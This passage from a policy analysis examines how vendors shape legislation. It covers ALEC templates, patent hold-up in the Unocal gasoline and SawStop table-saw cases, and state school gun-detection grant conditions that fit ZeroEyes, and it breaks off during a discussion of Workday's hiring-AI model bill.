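ALEC's history helps explain why legislators accept bills drafted by vendors. Whoever drafts a bill can also supply an expert to testify for it. ALEC's Asbestos Transparency Act required people with an asbestos-related cancer to seek money from a compensation trust before they could sue a company. Legislators introduced it in at least 32 states, and 12 enacted it. Mark Behrens, a lawyer who co-chaired ALEC's civil justice task force, testified for it in at least 13 states, where he was presented as an objective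 authority. In Colorado, the bill's sponsor said he hadn't known that Behrens also worked for the US Chamber of Commerce. A vendor's engineer can fill the same role at a hearing on a weapons detector.

The comparison with ALEC is weaker when it comes to who benefits. Any AI company benefits if a state makes it harder to restrict computing, so AI companies can support ALEC's template together. A law requiring one vendor's method helps that vendor and hurts its competitors, which might belong to the same task force.

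Even so, networks sometimes promote bills that benefit a few firms or just one. Hertel-Fernandez points out that ALEC's separate task forces let companies pursue narrow aims without pleasing its whole membership. Online education companies drafted ALEC bills that required pupils to take an online-only course to graduate. This created a compulsory market for their product, although more than one company could supply the courses. Another ALEC model bill protected a single manufacturer, Crown Cork & Seal, from asbestos claims.

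Party politics may also affect a vendor's bill differently. Hertel-Fernandez found that a shortage of resources mattered most where legislators already agreed with ALEC. Neither party is clearly more likely to favor a chatbot filter or a school weapons detector, so his results don't show whether a thinly staffed liberal legislature would be as open to one as a thinly staffed conservative legislature.

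Vendor drafts are also harder to find. ALEC publishes its templates because its members need to see them, so researchers can use software to match them against state bills. Workday's template was confidential. A vendor may also need only one state or one grant programme to make a bill worthwhile, so there may be no copies in other states to compare.

The number of states that adopt a model bill is a poor guide to whether it works. Cancer Treatment Centers of America, a chain of for-profit clinics, wanted access to experimental drugs and took the idea to the Goldwater Institute, a conservative group that writes model bills. The resulting "Right to Try" bill passed in 41 states and then in Congress. But about 1,000 patients a year were already getting such drugs through a federal programme that approved more than 90 per cent of requests. When reporters asked who had used the new laws, Goldwater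 pointed to two patients and a Texas doctor's trial with 200 people.

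## Earlier laws that required patented or single-supplier technology

A vendor gains most from a legally required method when it also owns the rights to it. American lawmakers and regulators faced this problem with gasoline, power tools and handguns long before AI. Those disputes ran for years, so we can see who paid and how each one ended.

### How a legal requirement raises the price of a patent

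The owner of a standard-essential patent, like Alder's in the hypothetical chatbot bill, can charge more once compliance requires the patented invention. Economists call this hold-up.

Suppose a refiner can make clean fuel with a patented recipe, or with an unpatented one that costs 2 cents more per gallon. The refiner would pay at most 2 cents a gallon for a licence. If it then rebuilds its plant around the patented recipe, and switching would cost another 5 cents a gallon, the patent owner can charge up to 7 cents, although the recipe is no better than before. If the law permits only the patented recipe, the refiner can't switch at all, and the owner can raise the fee until the refiner would rather stop selling the fuel.

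Private standards bodies try to prevent this by asking participants to disclose their patents and to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. A "fair and reasonable" fee should be close to what the invention was worth before it became compulsory. "Non-discriminatory" means the owner can't charge one competitor much more than another in the same position. Companies can enforce the promise, but they still fight over fees in court because it doesn't set a price.

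A statute can easily lack such a promise, because a bill can pass without the patent owner signing anything, and legislators may not know that the patent exists. An agency that knows about the patent may be unable to help. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator of household products, received requests to open a patented saw-safety technology to all manufacturers. It replied in *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) that it had no authority to license patents or control the cost of products.

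### Unocal and California's cleaner gasoline

In 1988 California's legislature told the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to cut vehicle emissions, partly through new fuel standards. CARB did no studies of its own for the main set of fuel rules and relied on research supplied by industry, including Union Oil Company of California (Unocal). The fullest account of what followed is *In the Matter of Union Oil Company of California* (2003), a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal competition law. Unocal never admitted the allegations, and the case ended before a judge ruled on the trial evidence.

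Unocal's scientists had studied how eight properties of gasoline affect three kinds of exhaust emission. In December 1990 the company applied for a patent based on the results. One of the properties was T50, the temperature at which half of a fuel evaporates. The limits that CARB's staff proposed at a workshop in June 1991 did not include one for T50. Nine days later Unocal presented its research to the staff to persuade them that T50 mattered. It had already decided not to mention the patent application. In August it wrote to CARB that it now considered the data "nonproprietary".

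CARB used Unocal's equations to set a T50 limit. In November 1991 it adopted limits on eight fuel properties, five of which also appeared in Unocal's pending patent claims. The following March, Unocal amended its claims to match the regulations more closely.

Unocal announced its patent in January 1995, after refiners had spent billions of dollars converting their plants. Six refiners sued to overturn it and lost. A jury set a royalty of 5.75 cents a gallon, and the refiners paid Unocal $91 million in damages, costs and legal fees. Unocal offered licences at 1.2 to 3.4 cents a gallon to companies that did not litigate. The FTC estimated that a royalty of 5.75 cents on every gallon of California's summer gasoline would cost more than $500 million a year, and Unocal's own economist testified that drivers would bear 90 per cent of any royalty. The FTC's figure was a worst case, since Unocal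 expected at most $150 million a year from licensing.

In 1994 CARB made its rules more flexible by letting refiners sell any fuel that a mathematical model predicted would pollute no more than a fuel within the fixed limits. This came close to a performance standard, but T50 was one of the model's inputs. According to the complaint, refiners still could not make large volumes of legal gasoline outside Unocal's patents without substantial extra cost.

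Unocal also belonged to a joint research programme of car and oil companies. Members had agreed not to patent the programme's work except to keep it free for everyone, but they could keep independent research to themselves. The FTC argued that Unocal's results became part of the programme's work once the company presented them there. One of Unocal's trade associations gave CARB a cost study that included royalties on other companies' patents, so the study could have included royalties on Unocal's patents if those had been known.

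In its defence, Unocal (2005) argued that the oil industry used "proprietary" to mean confidential and that CARB had shown a lack of interest in intellectual property rights. If CARB never asked about patents, that suggests regulators should ask about them, although it doesn't excuse a misleading letter.

An FTC judge dismissed the case against Unocal in 2003 under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which shields attempts to influence the passage or enforcement of laws from antitrust claims. The commissioners reinstated it in 2004. According to the FTC's announcement, they held that a company can lose this protection in limited circumstances, such as when it deliberately makes a checkable false statement that is central to the outcome of a nonpolitical proceeding. CARB's technical proceedings could qualify. Lobbying a legislature is much more clearly political, so a vendor that hid a patent from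 a state senator might be harder to pursue than Unocal was.

The dispute ended in 2005, when Chevron was buying Unocal for about $18 billion, according to the FTC. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2005) explains that Unocal agreed to stop collecting royalties, drop its lawsuits and give up the rest of the patents' terms. The FTC later estimated that this saved California drivers about $500 million a year, a figure that seems to assume the highest royalty. The timing probably helped drivers too, because the pending merger gave the companies a strong reason to settle.

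### SawStop and the table-saw rule

SawStop, a table saw maker, asked for regulation openly, unlike Unocal. In April 2003 Stephen Gass and others associated with the company petitioned the CPSC to require a system that limits injuries from touching the blade. SawStop's saws run an electrical signal through the blade. When a finger touches the blade, the signal changes and triggers a brake, and the blade's momentum then pulls it out of the way.

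The CPSC began a rulemaking on table saws in 2011 and proposed rules in 2017 and 2023. Neither proposal required SawStop's brake. A saw would pass if it cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe that approached the blade at one metre per second. UL, a private standards organisation, had found that cuts deeper than 4 millimetres tend to need significant medical attention. CPSC staff subtracted half a millimetre because the probe has no outer layer of skin.

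Other companies had found ways to meet this performance standard. Bosch sold a saw that used a small explosive charge to pull the blade down. In the CPSC's tests it cut 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres into the probe, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres for SawStop's saw. But SawStop took Bosch to the US International Trade Commission, which in January 2017 barred Bosch from importing and selling its saw because the saw infringed two SawStop patents. Felder, another manufacturer, later developed a system that uses electromagnets, but offered it only on a saw that cost more than $25,000, while SawStop's cheapest saw cost $900. Even a rule that allowed any technology would therefore have left most of the market dependent on SawStop's patents.

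The CPSC expected the price of the cheapest saws to more than double, to $400 or more, and total sales to fall by 17 to 50 per cent. These forecasts left out royalties. When judging whether a rule is worth having, economists reasonably treat a royalty as a transfer between parties and not as a cost to society, so the CPSC's estimate of net benefits does not show how much SawStop could have charged its competitors. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which speaks for small firms within the federal government, warned that most if not all small saw makers would leave the market. The CPSC's main response was to give companies three years to comply, hoping that more of them would develop their own systems.

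In February 2024 SawStop promised to dedicate one patent, number 9,724,840, to the public on the day a rule took effect. Its chief executive, Matt Howard, said opponents had identified this patent as their key obstacle (SawStop, 2024). CPSC commissioners Feldman and Dziak (2024) objected in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* that SawStop owned more than 100 patents and that Howard had declined to commit to licensing the others. Howard had told the Commission, "We are not a gatekeeper." In May 2024 SawStop sued Felder over three of its other patents.

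SawStop's pledge of a single patent mattered more than the number suggests. Most of the company's other patents had expired, while the pledged one runs until 2033, according to ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule*. But the lawsuit showed that SawStop could still use the remaining patents against a competitor. A promise to license every patent a rival needed on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms would have been worth more than giving away the most famous one.

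The CPSC withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025 and does not intend to issue a final rule (Federal Register, 2025). Any new attempt would need a new proposal. Ferguson (2025), the FTC's chairman, supported the withdrawal in a letter that called the rule's proposer the "sole patent holder" of finger-detection technology. His source for that claim was a newspaper opinion column, and the CPSC's own records describe the Bosch and Felder systems. But his broader concern about competition was reasonable, because SawStop had already used its patents to get Bosch's saw off the market.

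### New Jersey's smart-gun law

New Jersey's Childproof Handgun Law of 2002 tied a mandate to the arrival of a single product, though nothing suggests that a manufacturer wrote the law. A smart gun, which the law calls a "personalized handgun", is meant to fire only for an authorised user. The New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130* (2002) counted smart guns as available once a manufacturer delivered a regular production model to a dealer in any state. A countdown would begin after the attorney general reported this. All handguns on sale in New Jersey would have to be smart guns within 30 months, according to MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014).

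New Jersey legislators wanted to encourage smart guns, but under their law a dealer in another state who stocked one could have started the process of banning the sale of ordinary handguns in New Jersey. Opponents of such a ban therefore had a reason to keep the first smart gun out of every shop in the country. Armatix, a German company, was already selling one in Europe that worked only near a special watch. MPR News reported in 2014 that American shops did not carry it, partly because of New Jersey's law.

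Later that year, New Jersey's attorney general decided that the Armatix pistol did not meet the legal definition, because anyone could fire it as long as the watch was within range, according to the NRA (2023), the gun owners' lobby. So the law may have discouraged shops from selling a pistol that would not have triggered the mandate.

The law never created a compulsory market, and it probably reduced Armatix's sales. The mandate was not repealed until 2019 and never took effect, according to *Smart Guns in New Jersey*, a summary by the gun-control group Giffords. Legislators replaced it with the New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S101* (2019), which set up a commission to approve smart guns and required each gun shop to offer at least one approved model, while letting shops keep selling ordinary guns. A sponsor of the new law conceded that the old one had "restricted consumer access" to the technology,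 according to the New Jersey Assembly Democrats.

### California's microstamping law

California tried to avoid the patent problem in its 2007 law on microstamping. The law required new models of semiautomatic pistol to stamp tiny identifying marks on each cartridge as they fire it, so that police could trace a spent cartridge to a gun. The requirement would take effect only when the state's Department of Justice certified that the technology was available to more than one manufacturer, free of patent restrictions. A patent owner who refused to share the invention would have delayed the requirement without gaining customers who had no other supplier.

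The California Department of Justice issued the certification on 17 May 2013, more than five years after the law passed. The clause ensured that no gunmaker would have to buy a licence from a rival to comply, but it did not settle whether microstamping worked well enough to require. NSSF, the firearm industry's trade association, said that a firing pin could not mark cartridges reliably and legibly. Supporters blamed the industry, and Giffords' *Microstamping/Ballistic Identification in California* argues that gunmakers were able to obstruct the requirement because it covered only new pistol models.

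Both sides had an interest in whether microstamping worked, and the 2013 certification could not settle the question because it concerned only patents. In 2023, 16 years after first requiring the technology, California's legislature replaced the requirement with a series of steps. The state Department of Justice must now investigate whether microstamping is technically viable, write performance standards, license companies to produce the parts and check whether the parts are commercially available, according to the department's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping*.

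### When one supplier may be worth accepting

A device that prevents serious injuries may deserve a mandate even if only one company can supply it. Table saws are the strongest example. The CPSC estimated that about 49,000 people needed medical treatment for blade injuries in 2017, including roughly 4,500 with amputations. It estimated that these injuries cost society $3.97 billion a year and that the proposed rule would have a net benefit of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year.

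Better blade guards, a cheaper and unpatented remedy, seemed to have failed. A voluntary industry standard had called for them since 2010, but emergency departments treated about 30,100 table saw blade injuries that year and about 30,000 in 2021. Users often take the guards off to see the blade or make certain cuts. CPSC staff estimated that the new technology could prevent or reduce 70 to 90 per cent of blade injuries, which Adler called conservative in *Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler*.

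A high royalty may be acceptable when the benefits are this large. The CPSC expected net benefits of at least $2,293 from each protected saw of the smallest type, so the public would probably still have been better off if SawStop had charged $500 a saw. The royalty would also be paid only until the patents expired, and it would help prevent amputations, which are permanent. The CPSC's *Historic Table Saw Rule Could Provide Greatest Net Benefits of Any Rule*, a supporter's statement, objected even to the three-year wait for the rule to take effect, because it would mean 150,000 more injuries.

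This case has weak points. About 69 per cent of the estimated injury cost was pain and suffering, which the CPSC valued using jury awards. The best record of the brake in real workshops came from SawStop, which reported more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury. The CPSC's own tests used a probe, so they showed that the saws met the limit but not how many fingers a national rule would save. One CPSC study found that saws without the newer guards had seven times the injury risk of saws with them. If that result is right, the guards already prevent many injuries and the rule would have added less, but the flat national injury trend makes the result doubtful.

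Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic voted against the 2017 proposal because consumers could already buy a saw with the technology (*Statement of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic*). As a compromise, the Small Business Administration's lawyers suggested letting manufacturers sell unprotected saws if they also offered a protected model. New Jersey later chose much the same approach for gun shops. This approach avoids limiting buyers to one supplier's technology, but it doesn't prevent injuries among people who buy the cheaper product.

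The evidence was thinner or less direct in the other three cases:

- **Gasoline.** The harm was air pollution, so there were no injuries to count product by product. Unocal began by testing fuels in a single car, and the joint industry programme later tested the same relationships. The science had more outside scrutiny than the patent did.
- **Smart guns.** Armatix's pistol was not on American shelves in 2014, so there was no American sales record from which to measure accidents prevented. The attorney general's finding also showed that the pistol could fail at its main purpose if the watch was nearby.
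- **Microstamping.** The marks help police after someone has fired a gun. Any reduction in shootings would depend on whether police solved more crimes and whether that deterred others, which is much harder to show than a shallow cut in a test probe.

Only the table-saw rule was supported by both reliable data showing a large number of injuries and government tests of the device, and the CPSC abandoned it. New Jersey and California passed their mandates with much less evidence. A legislator who wants to require one company's AI product should be able to present evidence closer to what supported the table-saw rule.

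### Which lessons apply to AI

Unocal's case shows why lawmakers should ask for written disclosure of patents and pending applications before they use a company's research or wording. For AI bills, the disclosure should also cover anything else the company could sell to people who have to comply. A written risk assessment is hard to patent, so a company that drafts a bill requiring one may truthfully disclose no patents and still own the scoring software, the test cases or the training course for approved auditors.

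The table-saw dispute shows that a performance standard is open only if competitors can legally sell products that meet it. Before adopting one, legislators should find out who could block those sales and seek promises to license every necessary patent. This applies directly to AI devices such as weapons detectors. For audits and other procedures, it is more useful to check whether a second firm could get the data and accreditation it needs.

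New Jersey's smart-gun law mistakenly let one product's arrival create a duty for everyone else, even though a first delivery shows only that a product exists. An AI law with the same trigger would have the same flaw. Gun owners had reason to keep the first smart gun off the shelves, but an AI vendor might have reason to rush out a product that would trigger a mandate.

California checked that gunmakers could use microstamping without patent restrictions before it had settled whether microstamping worked. This sequence matters most for AI procedures, because an unpatented audit, which any company could copy without paying a royalty, would pass the same patent check immediately. A legislature could then require every AI developer to carry out an audit that misses the dangers it is meant to find.

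## AI detection mandates that fit one seller's product

Gun detection is the clearest AI example of legal requirements that match one company's product. In 2023 and 2024, legislators in six states passed measures with conditions that suited ZeroEyes. Governors vetoed two of them, and legislatures later repealed two others.

### How ZeroEyes flags a gun

Military veterans founded ZeroEyes after the 2018 shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Florida. Its software runs on a school's existing cameras if their resolution is at least 720p, according to Urgent Communications' *ZeroEyes earns key DHS designation, reducing legal liability for customers*. When the software detects a possible gun, it sends a still image to an operations centre outside Philadelphia or in Hawaii, where military and police veterans work around the clock. If they judge the threat real, they send the school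 and the police a picture, the type of gun and its location. ZeroEyes aims to do all this within three to five seconds of the gun coming into view.

The software detects only visible guns, so a pistol in a backpack doesn't set off an alert. Rob Huberty, a co-founder, told The Salt Lake Tribune (2024) that it can't always tell real guns from fake guns or other objects, and that reviewers would discard an image of something like a leaf blower. Because reviewers see only the images the software selects, they can stop a false alarm but can't catch a gun it missed.

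### Kansas: from a company name to nine criteria

ZeroEyes hired four lobbyists in Kansas for the 2024 session, after lobbying successfully in Utah, Texas, Florida and Michigan, according to Tim Carpenter of the Kansas Reflector. In February, Kristey Williams, who chaired the House committee on school budgets, invited the company's chief strategy officer, Kieran Carroll, to give a live demonstration. Because the hearing was "informational", competitors could not make their own pitch. In the presentation, ZeroEyes credited its alerts with about a dozen arrests in the previous year, Lieb and Hanna reported.

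After legislators took the company's name out of the bill, nine criteria remained. Kansas Office of the Governor's *Message from the Governor Regarding House Substitute for Senate Bill 387* (2024) reproduces them in full. Some were ordinary purchasing conditions: the software had to work with existing cameras, meet common information-security standards, collect no biometric data and come with a constantly staffed monitoring centre. The others were much narrower:

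- The software needed a federal anti-terrorism designation.
- Its developer had to have built it in the United States without any third-party or open-source data.
- It needed a patent "that includes a training database populated with frames of actual videos of firearms".
- Customers in at least 30 states had to be using it already.
- It had to detect three broad classes of firearm, at least 300 subclasses and at least 2,000 "permutations".

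Only the last of these concerns what the software can detect, and it is a count of gun types, not a measure of accuracy. A detector could cover all 2,000 permutations and still miss half the guns that pass the camera.

The evidence that ZeroEyes supplied these criteria is strong but circumstantial. Carpenter found that the features in the bill matched Carroll's presentation or the company's website. The patent clause is also nearly identical to one in Utah Code's *State board procurement for school security software* (2023). Two legislatures are unlikely to have written it independently, because a patent protects an invention and doesn't normally include a company's training data. But Kansas legislators could have copied the clause from Utah's law without the company's help. Sam Alaimo, another co-founder, told Lieb and Hanna that ZeroEyes was not paying legislators to write it into bills,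 and that those who did so were "doing their homework". His statement denies that ZeroEyes paid for the clause, but not that it suggested it.

Williams defended the criteria by arguing that student safety could not wait for a standard bidding process and that ZeroEyes had no alternative. The bill passed the House by 115 votes to 2 and the Senate by 35 to 2. Those margins are weak evidence of support for the clause, because the same bill contained the annual budget for Kansas's public schools.

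Carroll told the committee that monitoring 25 cameras in each of the state's 1,300 school buildings would cost $8.5 million a year, and 50 cameras in each would cost $15.2 million. The grant fund held $5 million, which districts had to match dollar for dollar. The combined $10 million could have paid for the smaller package, leaving $1.5 million for everything else. A year earlier, 188 districts had requested $14 million from the same fund for safety projects of all kinds. The new clause limited the money to detection software, compatible cameras and defibrillators. Governor Laura Kelly objected to a no-bid contract and wrote that schools would no longer be able to use these grants for communications systems or security staff.

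### Grants, contracts and one purchasing ban

News coverage often called these measures requirements, but most of them attached conditions to money that schools were free to refuse.

| State | Measure | State money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 2023 law ordering one statewide contract, which schools could join | $3 million | Repealed in 2025 |
| Michigan | 2023 law offering payments to districts | Up to $3 million | Repealed from October 2024 |
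| Florida | 2024 bill funding ZeroEyes in two counties | About $929,000 | Passed the legislature |
| Iowa | 2024 law on which detection software districts may buy | No set sum | Still in force in mid-2026 |
| Kansas | 2024 condition on school safety grants | $5 million | Vetoed |
| Missouri | 2024 budget item for matching grants | $2.5 million | Vetoed |

Missouri's budget item was less specific than Kansas's, but it still required the anti-terrorism designation. Governor Mike Parson vetoed it, writing that it "appears to describe a specific vendor's platform", according to ABC News' *Missouri governor vetoes school safety initiative to fund gun-detection surveillance systems*. He also cited a general need to cut spending and vetoed 173 items in total that day, so he might have vetoed this one anyway. Kelly is a Democrat and Parson is a Republican, which suggests that this objection does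 not depend on party.

Utah did hold a tender, in which its education board chose AEGIX Global, a local company authorised to distribute ZeroEyes. The board then postponed approval because of concerns about the software's accuracy and its ability to detect concealed weapons. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Despite concerns, Utah education leaders are poised to approve $3M for gun-detection* (2023) reported that officials said AEGIX met every requirement in the law. A product could therefore meet the legislature's requirements while the officials buying it still doubted whether it worked. The board approved the contract that December.

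Representative Ryan Wilcox accused AEGIX of "leveraging" its contract to get far more than the agreed $3 million, after some districts applied to spend part of a separate $72 million safety fund on ZeroEyes. AEGIX's chief executive replied that more districts than expected wanted the software. ZeroEyes had said that $3 million was enough for every school in the state. SDM's *Utah State Legislature Funds ZeroEyes AI-based Gun Detection & AEGIX Incident Management* (2024) puts the number of public schools at 1,086, which works out to about $2,760 a school. The cheaper Kansas package comes to about $6,540 a building each year. The two deals may have differed in the number of cameras or the length of the contract, but competing bids would have helped Kansas legislators judge whether their price was fair.

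A 2022 Michigan bill would have given a nonprofit $238 million in federal recovery money to hire "an eligible vendor" of gun detection software, according to the Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency's *School Aid Supplemental* (2022). The following year's law offered $3 million. The Michigan Legislature's *The State School Aid Act of 1979* (2023) limited the payments to software that had the federal designation and was "organically developed", with no third-party or open-source data.

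Iowa's law is the hardest to classify. Lieb and Hanna described the bill as requiring schools to install detection software, and the enacted text, the Iowa Legislature's *School Security Infrastructure, Equipment, Standards, and Funding*, contains the words "shall install and maintain". But that section applies to equipment a district purchases, so it seems to require districts to keep the software working once they have bought it. The Iowa Association of School Boards told its members that they could spend money from a state infrastructure fund on detection software under the law, and did not say that the law required them to buy it.

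Iowa went further than Kansas in another respect by forbidding districts to buy this kind of software from any company not on a state list. A Kansas district could still have bought a competitor's product with its own money and lost only the state's match.

### What the federal designation certifies

Kansas, Utah, Michigan, Iowa and Missouri all made "qualified anti-terrorism technology" a condition. The phrase comes from the SAFETY Act of 2002, under which the Department of Homeland Security approves products at two levels, designation and certification. Either one gives a company some legal protection if its technology is in use during a terrorist attack, according to the department's *Approved Technologies*.

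Customers also benefit. Alaimo told Urgent Communications that if a school shooting were a terrorist incident, the Act would protect the school against the resulting claims. This protection could be valuable to a stadium or a shopping mall, but it would presumably not help a school after a shooting that did not count as terrorism, or when a family sued over a false alarm.

The department also grants a developmental designation, which covers a product during further testing or a trial. It lets the company collect the additional evidence of effectiveness that a full designation requires, normally within 36 months, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Developmental Testing & Evaluation (DT&E) Designations*. ZeroEyes (2022) announced its developmental designation in May 2022, and ZeroEyes' *Michigan Funding* cited it as proof that the company met Michigan's condition. ZeroEyes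 did not announce its full designation until late 2024, according to SecurityInformed. It still had only the developmental designation when legislators in the five states wrote the condition into their bills.

A full designation is better evidence. Alaimo said the department tested ZeroEyes for more than a year before granting the designation. *Enhancing School Safety in Iowa*, a promotional article, lists real-world tests, audits, a quality assurance plan and favourable customer feedback among the factors that count towards one.

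However, the department's public list gives no detection or false-alarm rates for its products. The list also includes palisade fencing, a baseball stadium's security programme and live active-shooter drills, and no single test could apply to all of these. A school board can learn from the designation that federal officials judged a product worth protecting, but not whether it detects 95 per cent or 60 per cent of visible guns.

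### Omnilert's complaint and ZeroEyes' defence

Omnilert, a Virginia company that moved into gun detection from emergency alerts, sells a similar service with its own round-the-clock monitoring. In the spring of 2024, it had applied for a patent and the federal designation but had neither, and its products were not in 30 states. Mark Franken, its vice president of marketing, told Carpenter that Omnilert would "love to bid" and argued that competition would lower the price per camera, letting schools connect more cameras for the same money. Omnilert stood to benefit from competitive bidding and had hired its own lobbyists in a couple of states, but Franken's argument is a standard one for open tenders.

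ZeroEyes (2024) published a defence of its standards on 9 May, while the Kansas bill awaited Kelly's decision. It called the designation the best validation in the industry and argued that, because applying was free, the designation kept out only companies that could not or would not meet the standard. But Omnilert later said the process took several years, and ZeroEyes had help from a consultant who was once deputy project leader of the department's SAFETY Act programme.

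ZeroEyes' best argument was that companies serve their customers badly when they outsource image review to call centres. The quality of the reviewers surely affects how many false alarms reach the police. A state could deal with this directly by setting a maximum review time and error rate. ZeroEyes also said that developing software abroad exposes schools to supply-chain risks. This is a legitimate concern, and any competitor that develops its software in the United States can address it.

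The arguments about patents and data were weaker. ZeroEyes wrote that a seller without patents usually lacks stability, but a patent shows that an invention is new, not that it finds guns. The company also said that it owned every image it used to train its software, while all its competitors used other people's data and could face copyright lawsuits. A school can protect itself with a contract that makes the seller pay for any such lawsuit. Banning outside data could also exclude a detector that the extra images had made more accurate.

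ZeroEyes concluded that no other company came close to matching it. If that was right, testing every seller's software on the same footage would have posed little risk to ZeroEyes.

Jason Stoddard, who runs school security in a Maryland county and chairs a national council of school safety directors, raised an objection that would apply even if ZeroEyes won such a trial. He called AI weapons detection "absolutely wonderful" but said it was probably not the priority for 95 per cent of American schools, which need things like electronic door locks and security staff more.

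### Iowa's deadline and what happened next

Iowa's bill originally required the designation from the start. An amendment postponed the requirement until 1 July 2025, giving competitors a little over a year after the governor signed the law. Omnilert (2025) announced its own full designation on 27 March 2025, three months before the deadline.

Even so, ZeroEyes was the only company on the list of approved sellers that the Iowa Department of Homeland Security and Emergency Management issued on 21 July 2025. Omnilert may not have applied. Legislators gave competitors time to get the designation, but they left in place a ban on software developed with any third-party or open-source data. If ZeroEyes is right that all its competitors use such data, the designation alone would not get them onto the list, and the ban may exclude them permanently.

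Schools can learn little about accuracy from Iowa's list. *School safety, ch 13* (Iowa Department of Homeland Security and Emergency Management, 2025) requires sellers to certify that they meet the criteria and to confirm this every quarter, and the department can check. The rules require an interface that is "intuitive and easy to use" but set no minimum detection rate and no limit on false alarms. In June 2026 the department added protection for schools that had bought software before the list existed, if the seller later joined the list or the school could show that the product had met the criteria. Nobody attended the public hearing on that change, according to the department's *Unholstered weapons detection system* (2026).

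Utah and Michigan have dropped their single-supplier conditions. Utah Legislature's *School Safety Amendments* (2025) repealed the 2023 section on gun detection without stating a reason. Its chief sponsor was Wilcox, who had complained about AEGIX. Michigan's section expired with its one year of funding, and the legislature formally repealed it from 1 October 2024. Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 148* lists gun detection software as one option under a broader safety fund, alongside staff training, door blocks and cameras. Districts there can therefore weigh a detector against other measures, as Stoddard wanted. Omnilert now advertises its product to Michigan schools as something this fund may cover.

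### Missed guns and false alarms

Most of the public evidence for ZeroEyes' product comes from the company. In a leaflet in the Iowa legislature's files, ZeroEyes says that customers' 911 dispatch times fell by half in active-shooter drills, but the organisers of a drill can make sure that the gun is visible to a camera. The dozen arrests mentioned in Kansas are also limited evidence, because nobody reported how many guns the cameras missed in the same period.

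The leaflet also says that human checks "ensure no false alerts". That would require reviewers to catch every mistake the software makes. The smaller Kansas package would have covered 32,500 cameras. If the software wrongly flagged one object per camera per year and reviewers caught 99% of the mistakes, Kansas schools and police would still receive 325 false alerts a year. These error rates are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse. None of the laws in Utah, Michigan and Iowa required sellers to report their actual error rates.

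In December 2025, a Florida middle school went into lockdown after ZeroEyes reviewers passed on a mistaken alert about a student carrying a clarinet. The company defended the decision to send the alert.

The best-known false alarm occurred in October 2025, when Omnilert's software flagged a 16-year-old's bag of Doritos as a gun outside a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert had held its full federal designation for about seven months. According to a lawsuit described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), police officers, some with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched the boy and three friends. Someone had cancelled the alert more than ten minutes before the police arrived, but the responding officers had not seen the cancellation. A test of the software alone would miss part of the danger, because the boys were handcuffed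 even though human review had caught the error.

In January 2025 Omnilert's software did not detect the pistol that a student used to kill a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville. The school district said the gun had not been close enough to a camera. These three incidents can't show which product is more accurate, since nobody has compared them with the number of cameras each company monitors, but they do show that both false alarms and missed guns happen in schools.

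### When several sellers could comply

Now that two companies have the designation, a state could require it without making ZeroEyes the only eligible seller. Many sellers could also meet the demand created by a law the European Commission proposed in 2022, which would let authorities order online services to scan for child sexual abuse material and for adults grooming children. Thorn, an American nonprofit, lobbied for the proposal. It sells Safer, software that compares images with a database of known abuse material and uses AI to look for new material. Thorn has no shareholders, but it could still have gained customers from the law.

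Unlike the Kansas criteria, the European text stated that a service would not have to use any specific technology, and it provided for a new EU centre to offer detection tools free of charge. Thorn would have had to compete with those tools, other sellers and software that large platforms had built for themselves. The proposal was therefore not a single-supplier specification, despite lobbying by a vendor.

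But it would still have been a design mandate under a detection order, because the service would have had to scan and could not have offered other protections for children instead, such as safer default settings or better reporting tools. Matching copies of known images is an established technique, but software makes more mistakes when recognising new images or grooming, which requires judgement. In November 2025 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted a negotiating position that left out compulsory scanning.

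A gun detection mandate that both ZeroEyes and Omnilert could meet would be much like one that only a single company could meet. Schools would probably pay less, and neither company could claim that legislators had chosen it. But every school would still have to spend money on cameras to detect visible guns, even if its classroom doors had no working locks.

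## Bills in which the regulated company sets the scope and the test

A gun-detection company gains when a law makes schools buy its product. Workday, by contrast, sells hiring software that a law on AI discrimination would regulate, so it gains if the law covers few hiring tools or lets companies comply by checking those tools themselves. Its confidential model bill had both features.

### What Workday's template required

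The template dealt with "automated decision tools", software that uses AI to make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or promote. Its duties applied only to tools "specifically developed and marketed to, or specifically modified to be the controlling factor" in an important decision, according to the leaked text reported by The Record. Companies with such a tool had to complete an impact assessment, which they could write themselves. The template required no independent audit and gave workers no right to sue.

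Critics objected most to how these features worked together. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said the threshold "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law", because no company would volunteer that its software was the controlling factor. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said an employer outside the threshold would not have to tell workers it used an AI tool. Rejected applicants would then have little reason to suspect the software, and there would be no audit for them to consult.

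*Workday's Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level* (Laufer, 2024), a slide presentation for state legislators, put the company's share of American job applications at nearly one in four. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, has sued Workday, alleging that employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs and that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday says the suit has no merit.

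### One vacancy under two thresholds

Other bills and laws use the phrase "substantial factor" instead of "controlling factor". An invented example shows how much depends on that one word.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 20 warehouse jobs. Software scores every application, and a recruiter opens the 100 with the highest scores and hires 20 of those people. The seller markets the software as decision support and tells employers in the manual that a person should make every hiring decision.

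Under the "controlling factor" wording, the employer can argue that the law doesn't apply because a recruiter chose all 20 people and nobody built or sold the software to make that choice. But the score alone eliminated 900 people whose applications nobody read. That argument would be much weaker under a "substantial factor" wording, because a score that removes nine applicants in ten is a substantial factor in any ordinary sense of the words.

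Small changes to the example give different results:

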